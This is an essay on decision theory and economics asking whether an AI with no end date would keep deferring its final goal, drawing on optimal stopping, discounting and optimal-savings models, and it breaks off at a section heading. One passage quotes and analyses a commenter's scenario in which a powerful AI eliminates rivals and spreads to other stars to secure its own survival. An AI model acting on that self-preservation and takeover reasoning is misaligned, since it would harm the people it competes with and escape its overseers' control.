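# Would an AI with no end date keep putting off its final goal? Unbounded horizons, finite lifespans and discounting

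## The question and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, procrastinates when it keeps putting off what it values to get more of it later. People can only do this for so long because they age and die, and they plan with that in mind. An artificial agent might have no such limit. If it can repair and copy itself, it may expect to last indefinitely, which makes it hard to say when it should stop preparing and start pursuing what it values.

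The simplest case is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal in writing about AI. Suppose its presses make 100 clips a day, and a day spent building presses instead doubles their number. If the machine makes clips from the start, it has 100 after one day, 200 after two and 300 after three. If it builds on the first day and makes clips from then on, it has none after one day, 200 after two and 400 after three. Building first pulls ahead on the third day and stays ahead. The next morning the machine faces the same choice with every figure doubled, so building first still comes out ahead, and it builds again. After thirty days of this, it has made no clips, though it could make about 107 billion a day.

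This machine values clips for their own sake, which makes them its final goal (often called a "terminal goal"). It pursues presses only because they help it make clips, so presses are an intermediate, or "instrumental", goal. No single day's choice to build more presses and put off making clips looks like a mistake, but together these choices leave the machine with no clips, which were its only reason for building presses.

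### Where the question comes from

The paperclip case comes from a debate about charity. Kuhn (2013), in *A critique of effective altruism*, criticized a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways to improve the world. Commenters on the essay argued about whether aid to poor countries or work on distant catastrophes does more for the long run, and one of them used the machine as a warning. Better ways of gathering resources compound, so working on them can always be expected to yield more clips in the long run than making clips, and a machine that keeps following that calculation never makes any.

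Another reader quickly suggested solving this by discounting the future exponentially, so that a paperclip loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. The machine can then compare the gain from one more day of improvement with the loss from one more day of waiting, and choose when to switch. The reader added that the answer depends on whether the returns to improvement grow exponentially, faster, or more slowly.

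One good reply was that discounting leaves the machine just as dependent on how fast resources grow, and changes only the growth rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile. A deeper reply was that if a simple method of choosing gives a bad result, the fault may lie in the method. A designer who responds by making later clips count for less has changed the machine's goal. The new machine may well produce clips sooner, but someone who wanted as many clips as possible would have no reason to prefer it.

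A further reply questioned the premise, arguing that growth runs into barriers, such as the shore of an ocean or the edge of a galaxy. A machine that has captured everything within reach then has to decide how much to turn into clips and how much to risk on trying to cross the barrier. This seems right about the example above. At a gram a clip, the presses would need 107,000 tonnes of metal a day by day thirty and more than a hundred trillion by day sixty. A barrier means there is a sensible time to switch, but not necessarily soon, and that time comes very late if the barrier is the edge of a galaxy.

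A later comment in an online discussion of procrastination paradoxes raised the worry about AI in general. The commenter reasoned that any sufficiently powerful AI would realise that it could live for millions of years, possibly billions. It would conclude that it should first eliminate its competitors, because they could cut its life short and will never be easier to beat than they are now. It should spread to other planets, so that no asteroid or solar flare can end it, and then to other stars, so that no nearby supernova can. After that it can accumulate utility (a numerical score for how much an agent values an outcome) until the universe runs down. Meanwhile, it would keep putting off the ends that people care about.

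The comment makes three claims that need separate treatment. The first is that an AI with no end date would keep putting off its final goal. The second is that a finite lifespan, the obvious solution, would have to be long enough that the AI did not ignore pollution and resource depletion. The third is that any discounting of the future leaves an AI vulnerable to another AI that discounts less.

The claim that an AI would keep putting off its final goal assumes that it would pursue intermediate goals first. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of decision problems that might defeat even a superintelligent system, repeats the common view that an agent with coherent goals has reason to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its exact reward. It is therefore plausible that an AI would have these intermediate goals,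 but less clear that it would put off its final goal because of them.

The list is finite, so the comment supports a very long delay rather than a permanent one. Once an AI has beaten its rivals and settled enough stars, it has finished securing itself, and the argument gives no further reason to wait. For anyone alive today, a million-year delay is as bad as a permanent one, but the two need different explanations, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

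The last item is piling up utility. If utility comes from paperclips, an AI that piles it up is making paperclips, so it is no longer deferring its final goal. The comment also shifts from the AI's own final goal to the ends that people care about. An AI that never valued human welfare would always neglect it, but not through procrastination. It would neglect human welfare because it had the wrong goal, and changing its attitude to time would not fix that.

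The lifespan claim requires a life short enough to produce results and long enough to make the AI careful. A short life might force the AI to get on with its task. But if the AI gives no weight to anything that happens after its own end, and it is due to shut down in ten years, it has no reason to avoid poisoning a river whose fish will die in the eleventh. The comment offers no argument that a single lifespan can meet both requirements. It also assumes that an AI cares only about what happens while it runs, though a designer could in principle build one that runs for ten years and values the state of the river in a hundred.

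The claim about rivals requires a second agent, because an impatient AI that is alone in the world has no one to lose to. The fear is that a more patient AI would invest for longer and gain the means to push the impatient one aside. Whether that would happen depends on what the two can do to each other as well as on how each weighs the future.

### Policies, horizons and discount factors

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may reach. For the paperclip machine, "build for thirty days, then make clips for ever" is one policy and "build every day" is another. The difference between a policy and a single choice matters here because a series of choices that each look sensible can add up to a policy that nobody would pick.

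An agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts outcomes. A machine that counts only the clips it makes before the end of 2050 has a horizon that ends then, while one that counts clips no matter when it makes them has an unbounded horizon. An agent's horizon can differ from its lifespan. A machine with an unbounded horizon may break down next week, and the machine that watches over the river has a horizon longer than its life.

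The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's weight for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and steps of a day, 100 clips tomorrow count as much as 90 today, 100 the day after tomorrow count as 81, and 100 in thirty days count as about 4. With γ = 1, the agent does not discount.

These ideas combine in a formula that Casper takes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. The value V of a policy is the reward it brings now plus all the rewards it brings later, each one shrunk by γ once for every step of delay:

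V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on without end. If outcomes are uncertain, each r is an expected reward, which is the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A steady reward of 1 at every step has the value 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 1, a steady reward of 1 and a steady reward of 2 both have infinite sums, so the formula can't be used to distinguish them.

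For the machine with γ = 0.9, making clips from the first day is worth 100 × 10 = 1,000. Building for one day and then making 200 clips a day is worth 0.9 × 200 × 10 = 1,800. Building for two days first is worth 0.81 × 400 × 10 = 3,240. Each further day of building multiplies the value by 1.8, because capacity doubles while the discount takes off only a tenth. Building forever is worth 0. So a discount factor below 1 does not by itself make the machine stop building. Casper explains that, in general, the value does not settle on a finite number if expected rewards grow faster at each step than the discount shrinks them.

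The machine reached the zero at the end of that series by choosing the higher number every morning. It scored each day of building by the best future that building left open, which was to build today and make clips from tomorrow. That future never arrives, because under the same rule it will build again tomorrow. If the machine had scored the policy it was following, it would have got 0 on the first morning. Casper, a computer scientist now at Harvard Kennedy School, defines procrastination paradoxes in much the same way, as cases where an agent that naively maximises expected value gets caught in a sequence of situations, each of which it rates above any reward it can obtain in finite time.

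### Four things called procrastination

Writers use the same word for at least four problems. In each, the agent appears to put off its goal, so it is easy to offer a solution to one as a solution to another.

Sometimes there is no best moment to act. Casper describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step. At each step the agent may drain it or keep it going, which uses a fixed amount of utility. If the reservoir starts at 10 units and upkeep takes 1 unit a step, draining it after five steps leaves the agent with 320 − 5 = 315 units, and draining it after ten leaves 10,240 − 10 = 10,230. Waiting another step always yields more, so an agent that follows this reasoning forever collects nothing and loses 1 unit a step. A button that is worth more the later the agent presses it has the same structure without the upkeep. This problem is distinctive because no policy is best, even for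 a flawless reasoner.

Sometimes investing yields more than spending. A farmer who sows this year's grain instead of eating it gives up one meal to have several later. In such cases there may well be a best policy, with a date to stop investing, and delaying until then is not a mistake. The paperclip machine starts out in this position. It ends up with no best time to stop only because its presses keep doubling without limit and no date is the last that counts. The comment about the immortal AI is also mostly about investment, since its AI first secures a long future in order to have more to enjoy later.

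Sometimes the agent revises its plan each time the plan falls due. On Monday it prefers starting on Wednesday to every alternative, but on Wednesday, having learned nothing new, it prefers to start on Friday. This happens because how it weighs the same dates against each other changes as time passes. Economists call an agent time-consistent if the plan it judges best today is still the one it judges best when the later steps arrive.

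Sometimes the agent also leaves the job to a later self, or to a successor it has built, because it is confident that the later one will act. The later one reasons the same way and leaves the job too. This can happen even if the agent gains nothing by waiting and its preferences never change, because the delay comes from a mistaken belief about what the later one will do.

Some readers find all of this hard to take seriously. They object that real agents never face an infinite series of choices, and that many sound methods of reasoning fail when applied to one. The objection has some force against the reservoir and the chain of selves who each trust the next, because if either series has a known last step, the agent at that step has nobody to defer to and nothing to wait for. It has much less force against investment and revised plans. A farmer with forty harvests left can still use too many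 of them as seed, and a student with an essay due in four weeks can still put it off in each of the first three.

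## When there is no best moment to act

A machine has a button that it can press only once. Pressing at step 1 yields 1 unit of utility, pressing at step 2 yields 2, and pressing at step t yields t. Waiting carries no penalty, the machine never breaks down, and it does not discount future utility. If it never presses, it gets 0.

Pressing at step 1,001 yields one more unit of reward than pressing at step 1,000. Every step is likewise worse than the next, so no step is the best time to press. Never pressing is not best either, because even pressing immediately yields a reward of 1. These are the machine's only policies unless it chooses at random, so none of its non-random policies is best. A more intelligent machine would do no better, because there is no best moment to find.

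Putting a ceiling on utility does not guarantee that there is a best moment to act. Suppose a second button gives a utility of 1 − (1/2)^t when pressed at step t. That is 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2, 0.875 at step 3 and about 0.999 at step 10, and it never reaches 1. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 adds (1/2)^(t+1), which is tiny for large t but always more than zero. Pressing later is therefore always better, but never pressing still gives 0.

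The ceiling does limit how much the machine gives up by pressing. By step 20, the machine has less than a millionth of a unit left to gain by waiting, whereas with the growing button there is no limit to what it could still gain.

The difficulty does not depend on time. Casper reduces it to an offer from an all-powerful being who will give you as many units of utility as the number you name. Whatever number you name, a higher one would have been better. The payoff for naming 11 comes no later than the payoff for naming 10, so a machine would have no best answer however steeply it discounted the future. The button also lets a machine turn down each number in the hope of a bigger one, so it can end up with nothing.

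### When a best policy exists

Optimal stopping theory studies how to choose when to act based on what one has observed so far. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations, a payoff for stopping at each stage, and a separate payoff for never stopping. The payoff for never stopping determines what happens with the bounded button.

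Two conditions together guarantee that a best stopping rule exists. Ferguson labels them A1 and A2 and relies on them in his chapter *Applications. Markov Models*. Write Yₙ for the payoff from stopping at stage n and Y∞ for the payoff from never stopping. The conditions are then

A1: E[sup Yₙ] < ∞

A2: lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞, with probability 1

A1 requires the highest payoff available with perfect foresight in each run of the problem to have a finite average over many runs. (Strictly, the highest payoff here is the supremum, the smallest number that no payoff in the run exceeds.) A2 requires that if the payoffs from stopping later and later approach a limit, never stopping gives a payoff at least as high as that limit. If they keep fluctuating, never stopping must give at least the highest level that they keep coming back to.

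The growing button fails both conditions. The bounded button passes A1, because its payoffs have a ceiling of 1, but fails A2, because the payoffs approach 1 while never pressing yields 0. A designer could repair it by assigning a payoff of 1 to never pressing. The machine would then have a best policy, which is never to press the button.

Casper describes a gambling game that fails the other condition. The player starts with 1 unit and can quit at any time or flip a fair coin. Heads triples the winnings, and tails ends the game with nothing. Planning to quit after n flips has an expected payoff of (3/2)ⁿ, which is about 58 for ten flips, so planning one more flip always raises the expected payoff. But a player who never quits goes broke with probability 1. A2 holds because the winnings end at 0 and never quitting also pays 0. A1 fails because a run of exactly k heads has probability (1/2)^(k+1)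 and peak winnings of 3^k, so the expected peak, which is the sum of their products over all k, is infinite.

Selling a house satisfies both conditions. In Ferguson's example, offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller pays a cost c to see each one. For any c up to 1/2, the best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the seller holds out for 0.8 and sees five offers on average. If c is 0.0002, the seller holds out for 0.98 and sees fifty. If offers are free, the threshold rises to 1 and the seller never sells. A best rule exists for any positive cost, but the average wait grows as the cost shrinks.

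| Case | Payoff for stopping at step t | Payoff for never stopping | A1 | A2 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing button | t | 0 | fails | fails | none |
| Bounded button | 1 − (1/2)^t | 0 | holds | fails | none |
| Triple-or-nothing coin | 3^t after t heads, otherwise 0 | 0 | fails | holds | none |
| House, each offer costing 0.02 | offer minus 0.02t | −∞ | holds | holds | accept the first offer of 0.8 or more |

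A small penalty for waiting also gives the bounded button a best moment to press. Suppose each step of waiting subtracts 0.001 units of utility. Waiting from step 8 to step 9 adds about 0.002, which is more than the penalty, but waiting from step 9 to step 10 adds slightly less than 0.001. The machine should therefore press at step 9. The growing button still has no best moment, because each step of delay gains 0.999 after the penalty. So a ceiling on utility is not enough to create a best moment, but a ceiling combined with a steady penalty for waiting is.

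None of this requires the observations to be independent. *Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (Longnecker, 1983) gives conditions under which a best stopping time exists for payoffs built from running totals of quantities that may depend on one another. That time may be infinite, so the best rule sometimes never stops.

A stopping problem involves a single irreversible act, but most agents act repeatedly. For an agent that may live for ever, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that some policy has the highest value if value varies continuously, meaning that a small enough change in policy makes only a small change in value. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and that its rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their proof treats policies as points in a space, where two policies that first differ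 at step T are a distance e^(−T) apart, so policies that agree for a long time are close together. This space is compact, which means that any infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence that converges to some policy in the space. A continuous value function on this space has a maximum for the same reason that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point.

Continuity fails for the bounded button. "Press at step 1,000" and "never press" are extremely close together because they agree for 999 steps, but the first is worth almost 1 and the second is worth 0. Pressing later brings the policy closer to never pressing but raises its value toward 1.

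To ensure continuity, Lattimore and Hutter assume that for every policy, the expected value still to come after step t shrinks to zero as t grows (Assumption 7). Under this assumption, a best policy exists (Theorem 8). The assumption holds in every environment if the agent's discount weights add up to a finite number, as they do under exponential discounting. If the agent does not discount, the assumption rules out some environments.

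As written, however, Assumption 7 is too weak for an agent that does not discount. It applies to each policy separately, and the bounded button satisfies it because no value remains after a machine presses at step 1,000, and a machine that never presses never collects any. Yet there is no best policy. The continuity proof needs the value still to come to shrink at a common rate across all policies, so that for any small amount, there is a step after which no policy has more than that left to collect. The button fails this stronger condition, because at every step there is a policy with almost 1 still to collect. Discount weights with a finite sum satisfy it, since they limit what any policy can collect after step t, so the theorem holds as written for agents that discount in this way.

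Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their assumption, even near-optimal policies may not exist. A version of the growing button shows how this can happen even when every reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose that pressing the button at step t gives a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps. The total reward has no upper limit, and however long the machine waits before pressing, it could get far more by waiting longer, so no policy is near-optimal.

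Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same problem when they extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Ordinary AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but their version can use a utility function over whole histories. They warn that no policy is best for some of these functions, such as one that gives the agent 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t. To avoid this, they require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. A best policy then exists by an argument like Lattimore and Hutter's.

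The remedy of requiring a continuous utility function restricts what an agent can want, because under such a function nothing that happens late enough can matter much. Suppose someone wants a friend to keep a promise eventually and does not mind when. For them, a history in which the friend keeps it after a million years is as good as any, and one in which the friend never keeps it is a failure, though the two are identical for a million years. This desire seems intelligible, but it makes their utility function discontinuous.

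### Keeping value and collecting it

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, described what goes wrong for an agent that keeps waiting. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated their result in more standard mathematical terms. Dubins and Savage were studying a gambler choosing a strategy, but the idea also applies to the bounded button.

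Let V be the highest expected payoff that the agent could approach from where it starts. Let K be how much of that remains attainable in the long run if the agent follows a given policy, and let C be how much the agent actually collects by following it. K can't be more than V, because anything the agent can attain by following the policy was attainable from the start, and C can't be more than K. Dubins and Savage call a policy thrifty if K equals V, meaning the agent never gives up attainable value. They call it equalizing if C equals K, meaning the agent in the end collects the value it has kept attainable. A policy is optimal when C equals V, which requires it to be both thrifty and equalizing.

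For the bounded button, V is 1. A machine that waits forever can still collect an amount arbitrarily close to 1 at any step, so K is also 1, but C is 0 because it never presses. It is thrifty but not equalizing. A machine that presses at step 3 collects 0.875 and can collect nothing more, so K and C are both 0.875. It is equalizing but not thrifty, because it gave up 0.125 when it pressed. Pressing at any other step also gives up something, so no policy is both thrifty and equalizing.

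This also explains the paperclip machine's mistake. Each morning it checked which action left the better future open, which tests only for thrift, so it could pass the test every day without ever making a clip.

A different failure occurs when the reward does not grow at all. Suppose a designer wants a robot to escape a maze, gives it a reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else, and uses no discounting. Students of reinforcement learning meet this case as an exercise in which they must explain why the robot trains for a long time without getting better at escaping. The robot has no reason to hurry because it receives the same total reward whether it leaves after ten steps or ten million.

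A best policy does exist here, because any policy that is certain to leave eventually is thrifty and equalizing. The payoffs fail A2 in the same way as those of the bounded button, but A1 and A2 are sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. The robot can still go wrong because one more lap of the maze ties with heading for the exit. If it breaks every tie in favour of another lap, it never leaves, even though no single lap makes its prospects worse.

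The usual repair is to penalize the robot 1 unit for every step it spends inside, so that leaving after ten steps brings a penalty of 10 and leaving after fifty a penalty of 50. This better describes the quick exit the designer wanted. The growing button can't be repaired this way, because whoever offers more for a later press does prefer the press to be later.

### Does reason forbid pressing?

The buttons suggest an argument that a rational agent would never press:

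1. At every step, the agent could do better by pressing later than by pressing now.
2. A rational agent does not take an option if it could do better.
3. So at every step, a rational agent does not press.
4. So a rational agent never presses, and gets 0.

Both buttons satisfy the first premise. The second premise is reasonable only when there is a best option. Without one, it rules out everything the agent can do. If it rules out pressing at step 1,000 because a better policy exists, it rules out pressing at any other step for the same reason, and it also rules out never pressing, since every other policy is better than that. No agent can follow such a rule. Every agent in this situation ends up with less than it could have had, so doing so can't be a sign of irrationality.

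The machine could do better by pressing later, but it also doesn't follow that it should wait, because the value of waiting depends on what it does next. Suppose the machine at step t expects to choose well at step t + 1. It could get t + 1 by pressing then, so it values waiting at t + 1 or more, which beats the t it would get by pressing now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the machine never presses. But then waiting is worth nothing, and it would have done better to press at step t. The machine therefore cannot both forecast its own behaviour correctly and make the best choice at every step given that forecast.

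A common reply is that an agent should choose among whole policies rather than moments. This avoids the worst outcome, because "press at step 1,000" is a better policy than "never press", but it doesn't settle which step to pick. It also requires the machine to stick to its choice. When step 1,000 arrives, the machine can compare policies again, and "press at step 1,001" is still better. Its preferences haven't changed, since it ranked step 1,001 higher all along. To stick to its choice, it has to press knowing that it could get more by waiting.

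Some readers go further and argue that the machine can't choose to wait just once more. If its situation at step 1,001 is the same in every relevant way as at step 1,000, whatever leads it to wait at one will lead it to wait at the other. This is a fair point about a machine that can't tell the steps apart, but such a machine still has no best policy. With no clock and no memory, it can only choose a single probability p of pressing, which applies at every step. For the bounded button, the expected payoff is 1/(1 + p) when p is above 0, so a probability of 0.1 yields about 0.91 and a probability of 0.01 yields about 0.99. The payoff keeps rising as p gets smaller, but at p = 0 the machine never presses and gets 0. Since there is no smallest number above zero, no choice of p is best.

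It could instead settle for an ε-optimal policy, one within a small margin ε of the best. Sudderth worked out when a gambler's strategy meets this standard, a question that Dubins and Savage had not considered. With the bounded button, a machine that will accept a shortfall of a thousandth can press at step 10, and one that will accept a millionth can press at step 20. The choice of margin is arbitrary, since a smaller one is always better. But the choice hardly matters once the margin is small enough, so this solves the bounded button for practical purposes.

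It does not work for the growing button, whose payoffs have no upper limit for a policy to come close to. A machine that presses at step 1,000 gets 1,000 fewer units than it would have got at step 2,000. It could set a target, such as a million units, and press the button when the payoff reaches it. That would guarantee a result it considers good enough, but the payoffs give it no reason to choose a target of one million over two million.

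Casper suggests leaving the moment to chance, using a rule modelled on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. Each time the available payoff reaches a new power of two, the machine flips a fair coin, and it presses if the coin lands heads. It is certain, with probability 1, to press eventually. Its expected payoff is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. On this measure the rule beats pressing at any fixed step.

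The typical payoff is much smaller. Half the time the machine gets 2 units, and on average it gets more than 512 in only one run out of 512. A machine that always presses at step 1,000 would do better in the other 511. Casper accepts that the rule is not optimal, since a rule that shifts some of the chance of stopping to later steps does better. For example, the machine could wait until step 1,024 before it starts flipping. With the same sequence of heads and tails, it would then get 512 times as much in every run. Yet both rules have an infinite expected payoff, so comparing expected payoffs doesn't show that either rule is better.

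A machine that maximises expected payoff would also ignore the coin. Suppose the coin lands heads at step 2. The machine can press and take 2 units, or carry on flipping at steps 4, 8 and so on, which again has an infinite expected payoff. It will carry on, and it will do the same the next time the coin lands heads. Like the choice of a fixed step, the random rule works only for a machine that can hold itself to a decision. For the bounded button, the random rule has no advantage even then, because its expected payoff is an average of numbers below 1, and pressing at some fixed step always pays more than that average.

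### Wine, a charitable trust and an apple

In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?*, Pollock (1983) raised the same problem by imagining an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves for ever. Whenever the owner drinks it, it would have tasted better later, but an owner who always waits never tastes it. Pollock took cases like this to show that rationality can't require an agent to make the optimal choice, because there may not be one. In his later work on planning, he proposed that an agent should adopt a good plan and replace it if a better one turns up. This is sensible for most purposes, but the wine's owner can always improve on a plan by waiting another year, so the advice needs some limit on how often the owner may reconsider.

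Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, asked the question about a fund that earns interest and could therefore do more good later than now. If its trustees always wait for the larger sum, they never help anyone. Delay is harder to excuse here than with the wine. The bottle's owner gets a better glass by waiting, but the people whom the trust could help this year may die before it spends anything, and larger grants to others won't compensate them. However, trustees can spend part of the fund and invest the rest, which the owner of a single button can't do.

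Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She enjoys each piece, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden, and she values staying there more than any amount of apple. No single piece affects whether the total is infinite, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off eating it. If she follows that reasoning for every piece, she eats infinitely many and has to leave the Garden.

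They conclude that Eve can be perfectly rational at each step and still end up badly off, because she cannot bind herself. If she could commit in advance to stopping after some finite number of pieces, she should, even though a larger number would always be slightly better. On this view, the power to make binding commitments can be valuable even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

The case for eating each piece is stronger than the case for waiting at each step of the button problem. Eve loses nothing by eating this piece, even if she knows that she will eat infinitely many of the others. But if the machine knows that it will never press later, it loses everything by not pressing now. So the machine, unlike Eve, has a good reason to press as soon as it recognises that it always waits. But it has no way to act on that reason without concluding that it will also act on it tomorrow, when the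 payoff will be higher.

A binding commitment would solve this for the machine as well. It could fit a timer that presses the button at step 1,000 and that it cannot switch off. It would still have to choose the setting, and no setting is best. A person setting the timer instead would probably decide on other grounds, such as needing the machine for something else by then.

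## Investing first and producing later

Most agents, like the charity's trustees, can spend part of what they have each year and invest the rest. Since the 1920s, economists have studied how much such an agent should spend, and their standard model shows which goals lead an agent with no end date to put off producing.

Let k be the agent's resources, which grow at the rate g if the agent leaves them alone, and let c be the amount it spends each year on its final goal. Resources then change by gk − c a year. For a paperclip machine, k might be tonnes of metal and machinery, and c the tonnes it turns into clips. The model values a year's spending at

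u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where θ (theta) measures how fast extra output loses value. When output doubles, one more unit is worth a quarter of what it was if θ is 2, and about 71% if θ is 0.5. If θ is 0, every unit is worth the same, as it is for a machine that simply counts clips. (At θ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and economists use the logarithm of c instead.) The agent aims for the highest total value over all future years, and it discounts each year's value at the rate ρ (rho), the proportional loss of weight per year. An agent with ρ = 0 does not discount.

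An agent that spends one unit less now can invest it and spend more later. On the best plan, no such swap brings a gain in either direction, so the value of an extra unit of output has to fall by g − ρ a year, which exactly cancels the return on investing. That value falls θ times as fast as output rises, so output has to grow at (g − ρ)/θ. If the agent spends a constant share of its resources, then its resources and its output both grow at g minus that share. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

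c/k = (ρ − (1 − θ)g)/θ

If this share is positive, the best plan is to spend it every year. If it is zero or negative, no best plan exists, because the agent could always do better in the long run by spending a smaller share.

### The goal matters more than the horizon

Suppose an agent that does not discount has 1,000 tonnes of resources that grow at 5% a year. If θ is 2, the formula gives 0.05/2, so the agent uses 2.5% of its resources each year, starting with 25 tonnes. The other half of the growth stays invested, and output doubles about every 28 years.

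We can check this against other plans. With θ = 2, a year's output is worth −1/c, and the total over all future years for an agent that spends a share s is −1/(s(g − s)k). That total is −1.6 if the agent spends 2.5%, −2.5 if it spends either 1% or 4%, and minus infinity if it spends nothing. The agent has an unbounded horizon and does not discount, yet it starts producing in the first year, so those two conditions do not cause deferral by themselves. It doesn't wait because the value of extra output falls so quickly as output grows that abundance later does not make up for a long period of almost nothing now.

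If θ is 0.5, the formula gives a share of −5%, which no agent can spend. An agent that spends 2% a year is ahead in total value at first, but one that spends 1% overtakes it after about 107 years and stays ahead. One that spends 0.5% later overtakes them both. Spending nothing is worth 0. This choice has the same structure as the growing button.

| How fast extra output loses value | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
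|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | spend 2.5% a year | spend 4% a year |
| θ = 1 | no best plan | spend 3% a year |
| θ = 0.5 | no best plan | spend 1% a year |
| θ = 0 (counting clips) | no best plan | no best plan |

The calculation is simpler for the machine that counts clips. A tonne that it keeps for t years becomes e^(gt) tonnes, each of which counts for e^(−ρt) as much as a tonne today. With a growth rate g of 5% and a discount rate ρ of 3%, a tonne becomes 148 tonnes after a century, and those count for as much as 7.4 tonnes today. Each further century multiplies that value by 7.4, so the machine waits forever. If ρ were above 5%, it would turn everything into clips at once. Unless the two rates are exactly equal, it has no reason to choose anything between these two extremes.

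Whether an AI with no end date would keep putting off its final goal depends on the goal. The paperclip machine is close to the worst case, because it values its thousandth clip as much as its first. An agent with a goal it can finish, such as proving a particular theorem, has no reason to keep accumulating resources once it has enough. A designer who wants an AI to get on with its work might therefore choose a goal with sharply diminishing returns. This is more direct than making the AI impatient, though it also changes what the AI wants.

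### How economists met the problem

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that goes on forever with a constant population, and he refused to discount later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible". The total enjoyment of such a community is usually infinite whatever it does, so he could not look for the plan with the largest total. He looked instead for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from bliss, his name for the highest attainable level of enjoyment. A plan that reaches bliss after fifty years has a finite shortfall, so it can be compared with one that takes sixty.

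His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra unit of spending, should always equal the present shortfall from bliss. It gives the same answer as the formula above. With θ = 2, the value −1/c rises toward 0 as spending c grows but never reaches it, so bliss is 0 and the shortfall is 1/c. An extra unit of spending is worth 1/c², so saving must equal spending, and the agent spends half of its 5% growth.

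Sukhamoy Chakravarty writes in his entry on *Optimal Savings* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics that Ramsey was less concerned with whether a best plan always exists. Chakravarty had taken up that question decades earlier in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (1960), which examined a calculation by Jan Tinbergen. Tinbergen had assumed a constant return on capital, no discounting and a value of extra consumption that falls only slowly as consumption rises. His equations implied that the nation should consume the bare minimum in every year, because a unit saved today yields a little extra output in every later year, and the sum of those gains over an endless future outweighs any loss today.

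Chakravarty explained what had gone wrong by first considering finite periods. For any finite number of years, the nation's best plan keeps consumption low at first and raises it later. Lengthening the period delays the rise. As the period grows without limit, these plans converge on one in which the rise never comes and the nation lives at subsistence forever. Although each plan is the best for its own period, their limit gives the lowest possible utility in every year.

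He also found a gap in Ramsey's device. Suppose utility approaches bliss as consumption grows but never reaches it, with a shortfall inversely proportional to consumption. If consumption grows by the same absolute amount each year, the shortfalls shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Every such plan then has an infinite total shortfall, so the device can't rank them. The same kind of utility causes no trouble in the example with 5% growth, because consumption there grows by a constant percentage and the shortfalls add up to 1.6. Whether Ramsey's device works therefore depends on how fast the economy can grow as well as on the utility function.

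Discounting did not satisfy Chakravarty either. A high enough discount rate makes the total finite, but nobody can say how high it must be without knowing how fast consumption will grow. He thought economists who chose a discount rate to make the problem solvable were settling the main question by assumption.

Tjalling Koopmans found a different form of the problem in a 1965 paper for a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences (*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*). In his model, the population could grow forever, but diminishing returns to capital kept consumption per person from doing so. Koopmans showed that a best plan exists without discounting if each generation counts equally, whatever its size. If each person counts equally, larger generations get more weight, and there is no best plan unless the planner discounts.

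*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) explains why a planner would postpone a burst of consumption forever. The planner can build up capital and later let everyone run it down. If the population grows by 1% a year, a burst in 2170 reaches twice as many people as the same burst in 2100, as long as investment keeps up with the population in the meantime. It is always better to postpone the burst, so it never happens. According to Shiell, Koopmans named this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" in a 1967 article.

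This case makes permanent deferral look more likely than it does from the figures for θ alone. In Koopmans's model, each person gains less and less from extra consumption, but total value can keep rising because more people are consuming. An agent that can use its resources to create more beneficiaries may have a nearly linear goal, even if each beneficiary is easy to satisfy.

Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". A discussant in the *Study week* volume accepted the mathematics but thought the inference was fallacious. The discussant pointed out that if time had no beginning either, only a discount rate of exactly zero would work in a stationary economy. By Koopmans's reasoning, people would then have no choice about how to weigh the future, which is hard to believe. The discussant seems to be right that an ethical view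 isn't shown to be mistaken just because no plan is best under it, but someone who holds such a view needs more than "choose the best plan" to decide what to do.

Shiell's answer is to rule out every plan in which consumption per person ever falls. A burst of consumption has to end in a fall, so the planner has no reason to save for one, and a best plan exists even if each person counts equally. But this works because diminishing returns in the model limit how high consumption per person can stay. A paperclip machine whose resources grow at 5% without limit could obey the rule and still wait, because the later it started producing, the higher the steady rate it could keep up forever.

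### What ends the wait

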